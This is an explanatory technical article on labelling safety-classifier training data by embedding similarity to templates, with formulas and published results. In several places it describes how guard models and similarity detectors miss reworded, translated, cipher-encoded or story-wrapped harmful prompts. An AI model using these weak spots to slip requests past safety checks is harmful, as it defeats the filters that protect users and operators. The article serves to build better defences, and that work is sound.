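# Coverage bias when safety-classifier training data are labelled by similarity to templates

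## What similarity labelling is and how it is done

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels a text harmful or safe. Companies that run a large language model (LLM, the kind of text-generating model behind chatbots) can use a safety classifier to screen users' prompts, the LLM's responses, or both. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists public classifiers including Llama Guard 3, from Meta's guard series, and ShieldGemma 2, which handles both prompts and responses. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) compared several guard models on the same binary choice between harmful and harmless.

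A classifier learns that choice from labelled examples, and the result depends heavily on their number and quality (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024, *Safe-Embed*). Safe examples are easy to find, but harmful ones are rare in ordinary traffic. *Leveraging Organizational Resources to Adapt Models to New Data Modalities* (Suri, Chanda and colleagues, 2020) describes five content-classification tasks at Google in which the class of interest made up between 0.9% and 9.3% of the test data. At the lower rate, a team that reviews items at random has to read about 111,000 of them to find 1,000 positives. Deliberately provoking a language model can still produce few harmful responses. In the 41,944 prompt-response pairs of *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe.

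Reviewing is also slow and unpleasant. To build a set of harmful Reddit conversations, *Calling the Bluff* (2026) first filtered candidates with an automatic toxicity score, then had two people label each conversation independently and a third settle their disagreements. In *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models*, Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2022) emphasize that such work distresses annotators, which they say is partly why the available datasets are small. The largest one they knew of contained 2,043 disturbing images.

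Similarity labelling avoids most of this work. A developer labels a small set of reference texts, called templates, by hand. A program then gives each template's label to every unlabelled text that resembles it closely enough.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

"Resembles" needs a number. An encoder is a model that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called its embedding. One small and popular encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers per text. Training pushes texts of similar meaning towards vectors that point in similar directions, so the usual measure of resemblance is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

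$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add the products), and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result ranges from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction.

In two dimensions, suppose a template is at (3, 4) and a text is at (4, 3). Their dot product is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A second text at (12, 5) has length 13 and a dot product of 56 with the template, so its similarity is 56/65, or about 0.86. Moving the first text to (8, 6) would leave its similarity at 0.96, because cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the vectors.

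### The procedure

1. Write or collect the templates and label each one by hand.
2. Embed the templates and the pool (the collection of unlabelled texts) with the same encoder.
3. Compare each text in the pool with every template and keep the highest similarity as its score. In symbols, with encoder *E* and templates *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the score of a text *x* is *s*(*x*) = maxᵢ cos(*E*(*x*), *E*(*t*ᵢ)).
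4. Choose a threshold and give every text that scores at or above it the label of its closest template.
5. Decide what to do with the remainder, the texts that reach no threshold.
6. Train the classifier on the labelled set.

The templates are no longer used after the last step. The finished classifier processes new texts directly, and the templates influence it only through the training data. Developers vary step 3, for instance by comparing texts with a prototype (the average embedding of several texts of one class) instead of single templates.

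Step 4 involves an unstated choice about which classes have templates. The table uses invented texts and two-dimensional vectors. The harmful template is "How do I break into a parked car?" at (3, 4), the safe template is "How do I cook rice?" at (4, −3), and the threshold is 0.85.

| Text in the pool | Vector | Similarity to harmful template | Similarity to safe template | Harmful template only | Both templates |
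|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Ways to get into a locked car that isn't mine" | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.28 | harmful | harmful |
| B. "Steps for stealing a car from a driveway" | (12, 5) | 0.86 | 0.51 | harmful | harmful |
| C. "A simple recipe for lentil soup" | (5, −12) | −0.51 | 0.86 | no label | safe |
| D. "How do I change a car battery?" | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 | no label | no label |
| E. "A story in which an old thief teaches his nephew the trade, tool by tool" | (24, 7) | 0.80 | 0.60 | no label | no label |

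A developer who labels only harmful texts still needs safe examples. Labelling all the remaining texts safe is quick, and it is correct for C and D but wrong for E, a request for the same instructions in the form of a story. If the developer uses templates for both classes, a text is labelled safe only when it is similar enough to a safe template. D and E then fall into an unlabelled middle band and are left out of training, at least at first. This avoids the false label on E, but the training data now contain only texts close to one template or another and lack the difficult cases between the classes.

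*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes the appeal of the reverse of the one-sided version, which scores responses by their similarity to the average of known safe ones. The paper notes that this rule is transparent, takes few resources and seems to need labels from only one class, which is useful when unsafe examples are sensitive, incomplete or expensive to curate.

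### Weak supervision and pseudo-labelling

Similarity labelling belongs to a family of methods that accept imperfect labels in order to get many of them. Weak supervision is the broadest of these methods. People write labelling functions, which are simple rules that either return a label or abstain. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a rule that labels a review as positive if it contains the word "good" and otherwise abstains. A label model then resolves conflicts between the rules, by majority vote or a more refined method, and the final classifier trains on the texts that received a label.

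A similarity threshold fits this definition because the rule returns the template's label when similarity is at or above the threshold and abstains when it is below. Basic similarity labelling uses only this one rule, which makes it closer to an older practice called distant supervision. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) describes distant supervision as labelling data with a single heuristic and then treating the labels as if they contained no errors. Using one rule also removes a check that several rules would provide, since disagreements between rules can expose mistakes.

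Pseudo-labelling here means taking labels from a model's own confident predictions. In its best-known form, self-training, a developer trains a model on a few labelled examples, runs it on unlabelled ones, adds those it classifies with most confidence to the training set, and repeats. Self-training scores examples with a model that has already learned something about the task, whereas similarity labelling usually scores them with a general-purpose encoder that nobody trained to recognise harm. The two methods can be combined. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026), which deals with images, accepts a pseudo-label only if the model's confidence and the cosine similarity to the class prototype both pass a threshold.

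That work also gives the two measures for judging any such filter. Precision is the share of accepted labels that are correct, and coverage is the share of unlabelled items that get a label. For safety data, it is useful to compute coverage separately for each stated group, as the share of the group that gets the correct label for its class. In the table, both harmful labels are correct, so their precision is 100%, and they cover two of the three harmful texts.

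### Matching live prompts

LLM safety systems also use the same score to screen incoming prompts, which requires no training. Kim and colleagues describe systems that store the embeddings of known unsafe prompts in a database, embed each new prompt, and block it if its similarity to a stored one exceeds a threshold. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the same steps and lists as an advantage that operators can add newly discovered attacks to the database without retraining any model. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) bases the score on the three most similar stored jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety rules). If a prompt has no close match, it goes through a second check against documented attack strategies.

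Matching can also run on the model's output. In *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) compare candidate continuations with stored examples of toxic text during generation and reject any whose cosine similarity to an example reaches 0.3.

All these systems depend on their stored examples as much as similarity labelling does, but their gaps can be closed without retraining. If a live matcher misses an attack, an operator can store that attack and catch close copies from then on. A gap in a similarity-labelled training set carries over to the classifier, which does not use the templates once trained, so closing the gap requires new data and retraining. However, a trained classifier may recognise harmful texts that resemble no template, which a matcher alone cannot do.

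### Documented uses

The closest published match to the full procedure is by Sarridis and colleagues, who wanted a better classifier for disturbing images. They trained a first version on an existing dataset, ran it over 99.2 million Flickr images, and kept those it classified as disturbing with a score above 0.8. Most of these were false alarms. An annotator labelled 1,000 images of each class by hand, and a program gave each remaining image the majority label of the hand-labelled images within a set radius, if there were any. The program supplied 92.54% of the new labels. The method section defines the cut-off of 0.85 as a distance, but the value makes sense only as a minimum similarity.

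After retraining, accuracy on the original benchmark rose from 93.06% to 95%, a modest gain of roughly 21 images in a test set of about 1,080. The published comparison includes no classifier trained on the hand-labelled additions alone, so it is hard to tell how much the automatic labels contributed.

At Google, Suri and colleagues used similarity as one labelling function among several. They had millions of labelled texts but needed classifiers for images. They described both with shared features, such as topic, linked similar items in a graph, and propagated human labels from labelled items to their unlabelled neighbours. They set a threshold on the resulting score to make a labelling rule, then combined it with their other rules to produce training data from more than seven million unlabelled images per task. They added the similarity step because their other rules caught mostly "easy"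 positives and missed the borderline ones. Similarity can widen coverage compared with keyword-like rules, though that coverage remains narrow compared with the pool.

A better-known Google system passes labels between similar items for a different purpose. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline for moderating 400 million image ads from a 30-day period, far too many for an LLM to review. The pipeline selects likely violations, partly by embedding similarity to known violating images and partly by accounts' past violations. It then removes duplicates, groups similar ads and sends only representatives to the LLM, about 400,000 images. It copies the LLM's labels to other images similar enough to count as near-duplicates, which doubled the number of ads with a positive label. All labelled images are then used to find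 the next candidates.

Qiao and colleagues tested one policy, on content unsuitable for families. They report that their method labelled about twice as many images as an earlier non-LLM model, with higher precision, and removed more than 15% of the violating ad impressions. The method is more cautious than plain similarity labelling because it copies labels only to near-duplicates and sends images with a looser resemblance for review. They use the labels to enforce the policy and to find more candidates, and the paper describes no classifier trained on them. A later paper from the company, *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), uses retrieved examples to guide an LLM in classifying new kinds of violation.

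Text examples are fewer. *Semi-Supervised Classification of Social Media Posts* (2021), a project to identify posts from the sex industry, grouped posts by embedding and spread hand-given labels within groups that were nearly uniform. The first round left 37,194 of just over 50,000 posts unlabelled, and every group that qualified was labelled "no". *Form Without Function* (2026) studied posts by AI agents on the social network Moltbook. It gave each of 394,221 posts and some 2.1 million comments the toxicity level of the nearest cluster of annotated examples. It set no similarity threshold, so every item received a label, but the aim was to measure toxicity on the network, not to train a classifier. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used embeddings only to search 40 million posts from the social network Bluesky for unsafe ones that moderators might have missed. It then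 labelled a post unsafe only if it met the criteria of a defined moderation category.

Little has been published on similarity labelling for language-model safety. Live matching is well documented in this field, and so are methods related to similarity labelling. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a pseudo-labelling method for toxicity detection, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) trains a classifier of single tokens (words or pieces of words) on labels made by a rule. None of these works trains a guard model on labels assigned by similarity to templates. A developer could well do so without publishing the fact, since the method takes little more than an encoder and a few hours' work, but how common this is remains unknown. Evidence about the method's effects on guard models therefore has to come largely from related methods and from measurements of encoders.

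Similarity labelling marks a text as harmful only if it is close to a template the developer already has. Harmful texts that are unusually worded, disguised, or of a kind no template represents are therefore less likely to enter the training set than plain ones. The resulting difference in make-up between the labelled set and the pool is called coverage bias, and it can occur even when every label is correct.

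## Choosing the templates, the encoder and the score

The templates, the encoder, and the formula that turns similarities into a score determine which harmful texts count as close to a template. The formulas are the easiest part to compare, because much of their behaviour follows from arithmetic. Below, *z* is the embedding of a text from the pool, and *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the embeddings of the harmful templates. All have length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity.

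### Four ways to score a text

The basic procedure keeps the highest similarity to any template:

$$s_{\max}(z) = \max_i \,(z \cdot h_i)$$

A text needs to be close to only one template to score high. This suits a varied template set, because a single template gives a rare kind of harm some coverage and a duplicate changes nothing. However, a new template can raise scores but never lower them, so at a fixed threshold a larger set produces more labels, both right and wrong. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) shows this trade-off in live matching. It compares prompts in several languages with a fixed set of English jailbreak prompts. Larger sets caught more unsafe prompts but raised more false alarms.

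A prototype replaces the templates with their average:

$$\mu_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i, \qquad s_{\text{proto}}(z) = \frac{z \cdot \mu_h}{\|\mu_h\|}$$

The product *z* · *μ*ₕ is proportional to the average of the text's similarities to all the templates, so it favours texts that are moderately similar to every template over texts that are nearly identical to one. Suppose one template, about stealing a car, is at (1, 0) and another, about forging a passport, is at (0, 1), so that the prototype points halfway between them. A word-for-word copy of either template scores only 0.71, while a vague request for help with a crime, in the direction (1, 1), scores 1. Under the highest-similarity rule, the copies score 1 and the vague request scores 0.71. A single prototype works when the texts in a group are much alike, which harmful texts are not.

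If the developer also has safe templates, the score can be a difference:

$$s_{\text{diff}}(z) = s_{\text{harmful}}(z) - s_{\text{safe}}(z)$$

Each term can be a highest similarity or a similarity to a prototype. A closely related score, *z* · (*μ*ₕ − *μ*ₛ), uses the two class averages directly. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two classes have in common, such as a shared topic. In the table of invented texts above, the story about the old thief had a similarity of 0.80 to the harmful template and 0.60 to the safe one, so it reached the threshold for neither. Its difference is +0.20, and the car battery question's is −0.20. Labelling by the sign of the difference would classify all five texts correctly.

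The drawback is that the difference doesn't measure how close a text is to either template. A text with similarities of 0.30 and 0.10 also scores +0.20, although it resembles neither template. A developer can guard against this by requiring a minimum similarity as well as a minimum difference.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text is from a class average, scaled by the spread of the class:

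$$d_M(z,\mu) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings of the class vary in each direction and how those variations are correlated. If a class has a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along another, a text 3 units from the average is at distance 1 if it lies along the first axis and at distance 3 if it lies along the second. Differences from the average therefore count for less in directions where the known members of the class vary widely, and even small differences count heavily where those members hardly vary.

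With the same Σ for both classes, subtracting the squared distances leaves 2*z*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*μ*ₕ − *μ*ₛ) plus a constant. This is the difference of averages again, with more weight on directions in which texts vary little. However, for embeddings of 384 numbers, Σ has 73,920 distinct entries, far more than a few dozen templates can determine, so a developer needs many labelled examples or an estimator designed for small samples.

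### Why examples of one class are not enough

Kadadekar tested the rule described earlier, which scores a response by its similarity to the average of known safe responses. A recent detector of sleeper agents (models that misbehave only when a trigger appears) uses this score. The test covered two small sentence encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, and two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, whose last-layer vectors were averaged over the text.

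If unsafe responses mostly follow provocative questions, an embedding can separate safe from unsafe responses by the topic of the question alone. To rule this out, Kadadekar used matched data from two human-labelled corpora. From BeaverTails he kept prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and from PKU-SafeRLHF he kept pairs of responses to the same prompt with opposite labels. A third corpus, Aegis 2.0, was labelled by a jury of language models and has no such matching, so it serves only as supporting evidence. All responses to a given prompt went into the same split, either training (70%), validation (15%) or test (15%).

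Before matching, a score computed from the prompts alone separated the classes in the two human-labelled corpora with a ROC-AUC of 0.68 to 0.83. After matching, the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.55.

ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is here the probability that a randomly chosen safe response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank unsafe responses as safer. ROC-AUC requires no threshold. The table gives its range over the four encoders, except for the length and style scores, which use no encoder.

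| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe prototype | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of class averages | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Linear classifier trained on the labels | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

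On the human-labelled corpora, similarity to the safe prototype performed close to chance, and on Aegis it tended to rank unsafe responses as safer than safe ones. A classifier fitted to surface features such as length, punctuation and capital letters did better on every corpus. With the same embeddings, the difference of averages beat chance in all twelve combinations of corpus and encoder.

Kadadekar set each threshold so that about 5% of the unsafe validation responses would pass as safe. On PKU-SafeRLHF with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the prototype accepted 6.1% of the safe test responses and 6.4% of the unsafe ones. The test set holds equal numbers of each, so about half of the responses labelled safe were unsafe. The difference of averages accepted 17.0% of the safe responses and 5.2% of the unsafe ones, so about 77% of the responses it labelled safe were safe, but it left 83% of the safe responses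 unlabelled. On BeaverTails, it accepted at most 9.5% of the safe responses with any encoder.

Kadadekar also proves that safe examples alone cannot determine which direction in the embedding space leads from unsafe to safe. The argument is short:

1. Let *e* be the direction of the safe average and *a* the length of that average. The embeddings have length 1 but do not all point the same way, so *a* is less than 1.
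2. A response's score is *z* · *e*. Averaged over the safe responses, this equals *a*.
3. Imagine that every unsafe response is at either *e* or −*e*, in proportions (1 + *b*)/2 and (1 − *b*)/2. Their average score is *b*, which can have any value from 0 to 1.
4. The gap between the average safe score and the average unsafe score is therefore *a* − *b*. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.2, safe responses score 0.4 higher on average. If *b* is 0.9, unsafe responses score 0.3 higher.

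The safe responses are identical in both cases, so no amount of safe data can tell the cases apart. The problem arises in practice, since the cosine between the measured safe and unsafe averages was between 0.825 and 0.999, and the unsafe average often extended further in their common direction. If the score is instead the difference *z* · (*μ*ₛ − *μ*ᵤ), where *μ*ᵤ is the average of the unsafe responses, the average safe score minus the average unsafe score is the squared length of *μ*ₛ − *μ*ᵤ, which cannot be negative. This guarantees the right order on average, but not a high ROC-AUC.

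The algebra is the same whichever class is the safe one, so a prototype built only from harmful texts has the same weakness. The highest-similarity rule with a high threshold is less affected, since near-copies of a harmful request are usually harmful too. But harmful templates alone still don't show how many safe texts are equally close to them.

A developer without unsafe labels might hope to use the pool itself as the second reference point. In theory this works. If a share *π* of the pool is unsafe and the pool is otherwise like the labelled data, its average is *μ*ₘ = (1 − *π*)*μ*ₛ + *πμ*ᵤ, and therefore

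$$\mu_s - \mu_m = \pi\,(\mu_s - \mu_u)$$

This points in the right direction but is shorter. With unlabelled references that were 29% to 57% unsafe, the method kept most of the advantage on the human-labelled corpora. With references that were only 5% unsafe, ROC-AUC fell to about chance: 0.481–0.530 on BeaverTails, 0.483–0.533 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.460–0.563 on Aegis. The useful signal shrinks as the unsafe share *π* falls, but the random differences between two samples of safe responses do not. In these data those differences were 0.6 to 1.4 times the distance between the class averages, so a signal of 0.05 times that distance is lost among them. Ordinary traffic often has an unsafe share this low, as the rates of 0.9% to 9.3% in the Google tasks suggest.

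Replacing the 5% reference with a modest number of labelled unsafe responses from other prompts solved most of the problem. With 105, 634 and 80 such responses in the three corpora, ROC-AUC reached 0.571–0.612, 0.625–0.693 and 0.720–0.791, respectively.

Kadadekar states most of the study's limits. The study covers only English responses, two families of encoders and cosine similarity to one average, so it is not evidence against Mahalanobis distance, several prototypes per class or trained guard models. It scores responses but does not train a classifier on the resulting labels, so it does not show how much of the error such a classifier would inherit.

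### Methods with prototypes of both classes

Moderation methods that represent both classes get much better results, though they also use far more labelled data than a typical template set. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, take their vectors from inside the language model that is about to answer the prompt. At each layer they read the vector at the prompt's last token and compute its Mahalanobis distance to a safe and a harmful average, with one Σ for both classes. They turn the two distances into a probability of harm, then combine the layers with learned weights, most of which a penalty pushes to zero. (The printed formula for the probability lacks a minus sign. Taken literally, it favours the more distant class.)

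The prototype method takes its prototypes from the training set of WildGuardMix, which mixes plain and disguised prompts, and was tested on eight datasets. Performance was measured by F1, which combines precision and recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) in one number up to 100. The method's average F1 ranged from 86.0 to 90.2 across four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. WildGuard, the best of the five dedicated guard models in the comparison, averaged 88.9, and Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.6. The prototype method flagged only about 1% of ordinary benign prompts.

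The choice of distance explains a large part of this. With only the last layer, Mahalanobis distance raised the average F1 by 6 to 10 points over Euclidean distance, depending on the language model. Combining layers added another 1 to 3 points.

Their results also depend heavily on where the examples come from. HarmBench is a test set of 239 harmful prompts and no safe ones, so its F1 scores can be converted into counts. With the language model Mistral-7B, prototypes from WildGuardMix detected 235 of the 239 prompts, while prototypes from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' queries to a chatbot, detected 124. The source of the examples matters more than their number. On all four language models, 100 random examples from WildGuardMix gave a better F1 on that dataset's test prompts than the whole ToxicChat training set.

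Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, use several prototypes per class. They first fine-tune a sentence encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, on pairs of texts, so that texts with the same safety label move together and texts with different labels move apart. A clustering algorithm then divides each class into 4 to 12 groups, and the average of each group becomes a prototype. If *d*ₕ and *d*ᵦ are the cosine distances (1 minus the similarity) to the nearest harmful and the nearest benign prototype, the score is

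$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d_b - d_h)/T}}$$

The constant *T* controls how sharply the score changes but does not affect the ranking. The second form shows that the ranking depends only on *d*ᵦ − *d*ₕ, which is the difference score from above with the highest similarity taken over prototypes instead of single templates.

With a fine-tuned encoder, the prototype method's accuracy on three large test sets was 94.1% (WildGuardMix), 95.2% (WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful and benign prompts) and 80.5% (question-answer pairs from BeaverTails). A logistic classifier trained on the same embeddings scored 0.3, 0.3 and 1.8 points higher. Without fine-tuning, the prototype method's accuracy fell to 79.3%, 78.7% and 71.3%. These lower figures are a better guide for similarity labelling, which usually uses an encoder that hasn't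 been fine-tuned, although they still come from prototypes built from thousands of labelled texts.

To test performance on unfamiliar data, Qiu and Li built detectors on each of four datasets and applied them unchanged to the other three. The fourth dataset, TomGibbs, contains jailbreaks written in word-substitution ciphers. Over the twelve combinations, the prototypes averaged 71.9% accuracy and the logistic classifier 70.3%, which Qiu and Li interpret as a sign that the prototypes are more robust. The prototypes raised fewer false alarms (32.6% of benign inputs against 47.3%) but missed more harmful inputs (26.1% against 16.7%). In the worst case, prototypes built from BeaverTails missed 58% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak. Both accuracy averages are slightly inflated because WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts.

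In one experiment, they continued fine-tuning the encoder so that different groups of harmful texts also moved apart from each other. The groups became much more distinct, but ROC-AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTails. This suggests that an encoder that separates kinds of harm well may be worse at separating harmful texts from benign ones.

These two projects used their prototypes to classify inputs directly and did not label a pool for training another classifier. Their results therefore show how well two-sided scores can separate the classes, but not what a classifier would learn from labels based on those scores.

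### What encoders capture

A general-purpose encoder judges two texts similar mostly by their topic, but the intent behind a request may depend on a single word. Kim and colleagues measured this in 2024 with eleven encoders and 250 pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe, based on the XSTest test suite. In one pair, the safe prompt asks for the best way to steal a car in the video game GTA 4, and the unsafe prompt asks for the best way to steal one in real life.

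Raw cosine similarities are not comparable between encoders. For random pairs of prompts, the average was 0.09 with the encoder SBERT-all and 0.72 with ST5-Base. Kim and colleagues therefore subtracted each encoder's random-pair average *c* and rescaled:

$$\cos_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\cos - c}{1 - c}$$

On this scale, 0 means no more similar than two random prompts, and 1 means identical. Averaged over the encoders, similarity within pairs was lowest for figurative language (0.36) and fairly low for words with both a harmless and a harmful sense (0.42). It was highest for pairs that differ in context, such as the game and real life (0.59), and for pairs made up of a factual question about history and a request to justify an atrocity or a war (0.64).

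The pairs that differ in context had an average raw similarity of about 0.90 with ST5-Base. At a threshold of 0.85, a harmful template about car theft would therefore label many questions about car theft in video games as harmful. The same pairs averaged about 0.68 with SBERT-all, so a threshold that works for one encoder may not work for another.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether encoders group prompts by kind of harm. They took 939 unsafe prompts covering twelve kinds of harm and measured what share of each prompt's ten nearest neighbours were of the same kind. The share was highest for leaks of personal information and for stereotypes, lowest for disinformation, and second lowest for hate speech. Disinformation ranges from rumours about 5G networks to spam comments, so one template covers less of it than of a narrower category.

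Larger versions of one encoder family, ST5, did better on both tests, but scores on general benchmarks predicted these results poorly. Two encoders with leading benchmark scores at the time grouped harms less well than ST5-Base, the smallest ST5 model. The study used only short, simple English prompts without jailbreaks, and the encoders date from 2024 or earlier. Low similarity within a pair shows that the encoder separates those two texts, but not that it places harmful texts together.

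*Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness, in which embeddings of general meaning often put the safe and unsafe prompts in an XSTest pair close together. To address this, it joins such an embedding to an internal vector from a safety-trained model, which can reflect signs of intent such as explicitness or evasion.

General embeddings contain some information about safety. In Kadadekar's data, a linear classifier reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.86 on embeddings where similarity to the safe prototype failed. The classifier learns which directions separate the classes, whereas plain cosine similarity weights all directions equally, so topic dominates the score. Safe templates, Mahalanobis distance and fine-tuning each give those directions more weight, but each requires more labelled data than harmful templates alone.

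### Building a template set

These findings suggest some rules for a developer with a few days and a limited labelling budget. No study has compared template sets for training a guard model, so the rules are inferences from related evidence.

- Begin with the harm categories in the content policy and write templates for each one. Broad categories such as disinformation need more templates than narrow ones such as requests for a private person's telephone number.
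- Vary the wording within each category. Include direct questions, instructions, stories and role-play, preferably taken from real prompts. The gap between prototypes from WildGuardMix and from ToxicChat suggests that 100 examples of the right sort are worth more than thousands of others.
- Keep the templates separate or average them only within groups of similar texts. One average over the whole harmful class favours vague texts.
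- For every harmful template, write a safe one on the same topic that changes as little as possible. If the harmful templates are about crime and the safe ones about cooking, the difference score measures topic, and a crime novelist's question gets a harmful label. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 generate five safe variants of each unsafe prompt, which saves time, though a person should check that the variants really are safe.
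- Cover the languages in the pool. With a multilingual encoder, English templates can catch translations of well-known attacks. On test sets dominated by standard jailbreaks, *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* reports a ROC-AUC of up to 0.993, with 78% to 92% of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Detection was unreliable on more varied or reworded unsafe prompts, so harms that speakers of a language phrase in their own way need templates in that language.
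- Include long texts and check the encoder's length limit. In Kadadekar's set-up all-MiniLM-L6-v2 read at most 256 tokens and all-mpnet-base-v2 at most 384. If a harmful request comes after a long opening story, it may have no effect on the embedding at all. Splitting long texts into passages and scoring each one avoids this, at the price of more chances for a false match.
- Before labelling the pool, try the encoder and the score on a small set of hand-labelled texts that are not templates. It should include harmful and safe texts on the same topics. Compute the average similarity of random pairs, the similarity within matched pairs and the ROC-AUC, and compare the last with what text length alone achieves. If length does as well, the labels will be worth little at any threshold.

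## Which inputs fall far from the templates

Once a developer has fixed the templates, encoder, score and threshold, each group of harmful texts has a definite coverage, and the size of the coverage bias follows by arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's share of the harmful texts in the pool and *c* its coverage. Its share *q* of the correctly labelled harmful texts is then

$$q_g = \frac{p_g\,c_g}{\sum_j p_j\,c_j}$$

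The table applies this to an invented pool with 1,000 harmful texts.

| Group | Harmful texts in the pool | Coverage | Labelled harmful | Share of the labelled harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 700 | 80% | 560 | 88.9% |
| Atypical | 150 | 40% | 60 | 9.5% |
| Adversarial | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1.6% |
| Novel | 50 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

All 630 labels are correct, but plain requests make up 89% of the labelled harmful texts, compared with 70% of the harmful texts in the pool. If coverage were 63% in every group, the labelled set would still contain 630 texts, and its make-up would match the pool's. Coverage bias therefore comes from differences in coverage between groups, not from low coverage alone.

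Whether the last three groups have lower coverage depends on the encoder and has to be measured, because the groups are defined by wording, disguise and kind of harm, not by similarity. Few researchers have measured this on harmful texts.

### Atypical inputs

A request can have the same meaning as a template but differ from it in wording, length, register or language. The more the encoder relies on the words themselves, the more these differences lower the similarity score. The drop can be largest with a method that compares only words.

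Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested two automatic methods of identifying a language model's refusals of harmful instructions, using 50 responses they had labelled by hand. Searching for fixed phrases such as "I'm sorry" found 36% of the refusals and produced no false matches. A guard model found 84% but mistook 12% of the other responses for refusals. The overall accuracies, 68% and 86%, imply that 25 of the 50 responses were refusals, so the phrase search found 9 and the guard model 21. The exact rates are uncertain with so few responses, but the gap is large.

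This was phrase matching on refusals rather than embedding similarity on harmful requests, but it shows that a fixed list of references can have perfect precision and still miss most of a class. Refusals vary a great deal. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl et al., 2024) divides them into 16 categories, which cover both things a model is unable to do and things it should not do. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) includes a refusal with none of the usual phrases. When asked for statistics to support a stereotype about blondes, the model Qwen3-8B replied that no credible evidence for it exists.

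An encoder also responds to meaning, so rewording should affect it less. *PTEB* (2025) used language models to paraphrase the texts in standard encoder tests. Averaged over the encoders, scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets. The paper suggests that high scores on the original texts may depend partly on shared wording. It also notes that single words carry disproportionate weight in short texts. Many prompts and templates are only one sentence long, so replacing the usual word with a slang term could remove much of a prompt's similarity to a template.

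*Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) reports the distribution of similarities between ordinary texts and their machine paraphrases. Most paraphrases stayed close to the original, but some fell below 0.9, and the project discarded those below 0.80 as poor paraphrases. With a similar encoder, a threshold of 0.85 would probably accept most straightforward rewordings of a template. But machine paraphrases tend to follow the original sentence by sentence, while someone who asks for something harmful indirectly may leave out the words that identify it.

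Translation has a larger effect. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a moderation classifier for Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. While choosing an encoder, they compared English sentences from RabakBench, a Singaporean safety test set, with a language model's translations of them. The table shows the average cosine similarity for four of the encoders.

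| Encoder | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 0.759 | 0.849 | 0.739 |
| embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 0.740 | 0.809 | 0.696 |
| bge-m3 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.641 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.661 | 0.645 | 0.351 |

At a threshold of 0.85, the average translation would not match its English original in any of the twelve cases. These averages don't show the spread of scores, and without averages for random pairs they can't be used to compare encoders. Poor translation may also account for part of the gap. Tan and colleagues reviewed translations made for another part of the project and suspected that the language model sometimes lost the toxicity of the original.

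An embedding can contain the information a classifier needs even when the similarity is low. Tan and colleagues' best-performing classifier was trained on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, although that model put Malay and Tamil translations further from the English than embed-multilingual-v3.0 and bge-m3 did.

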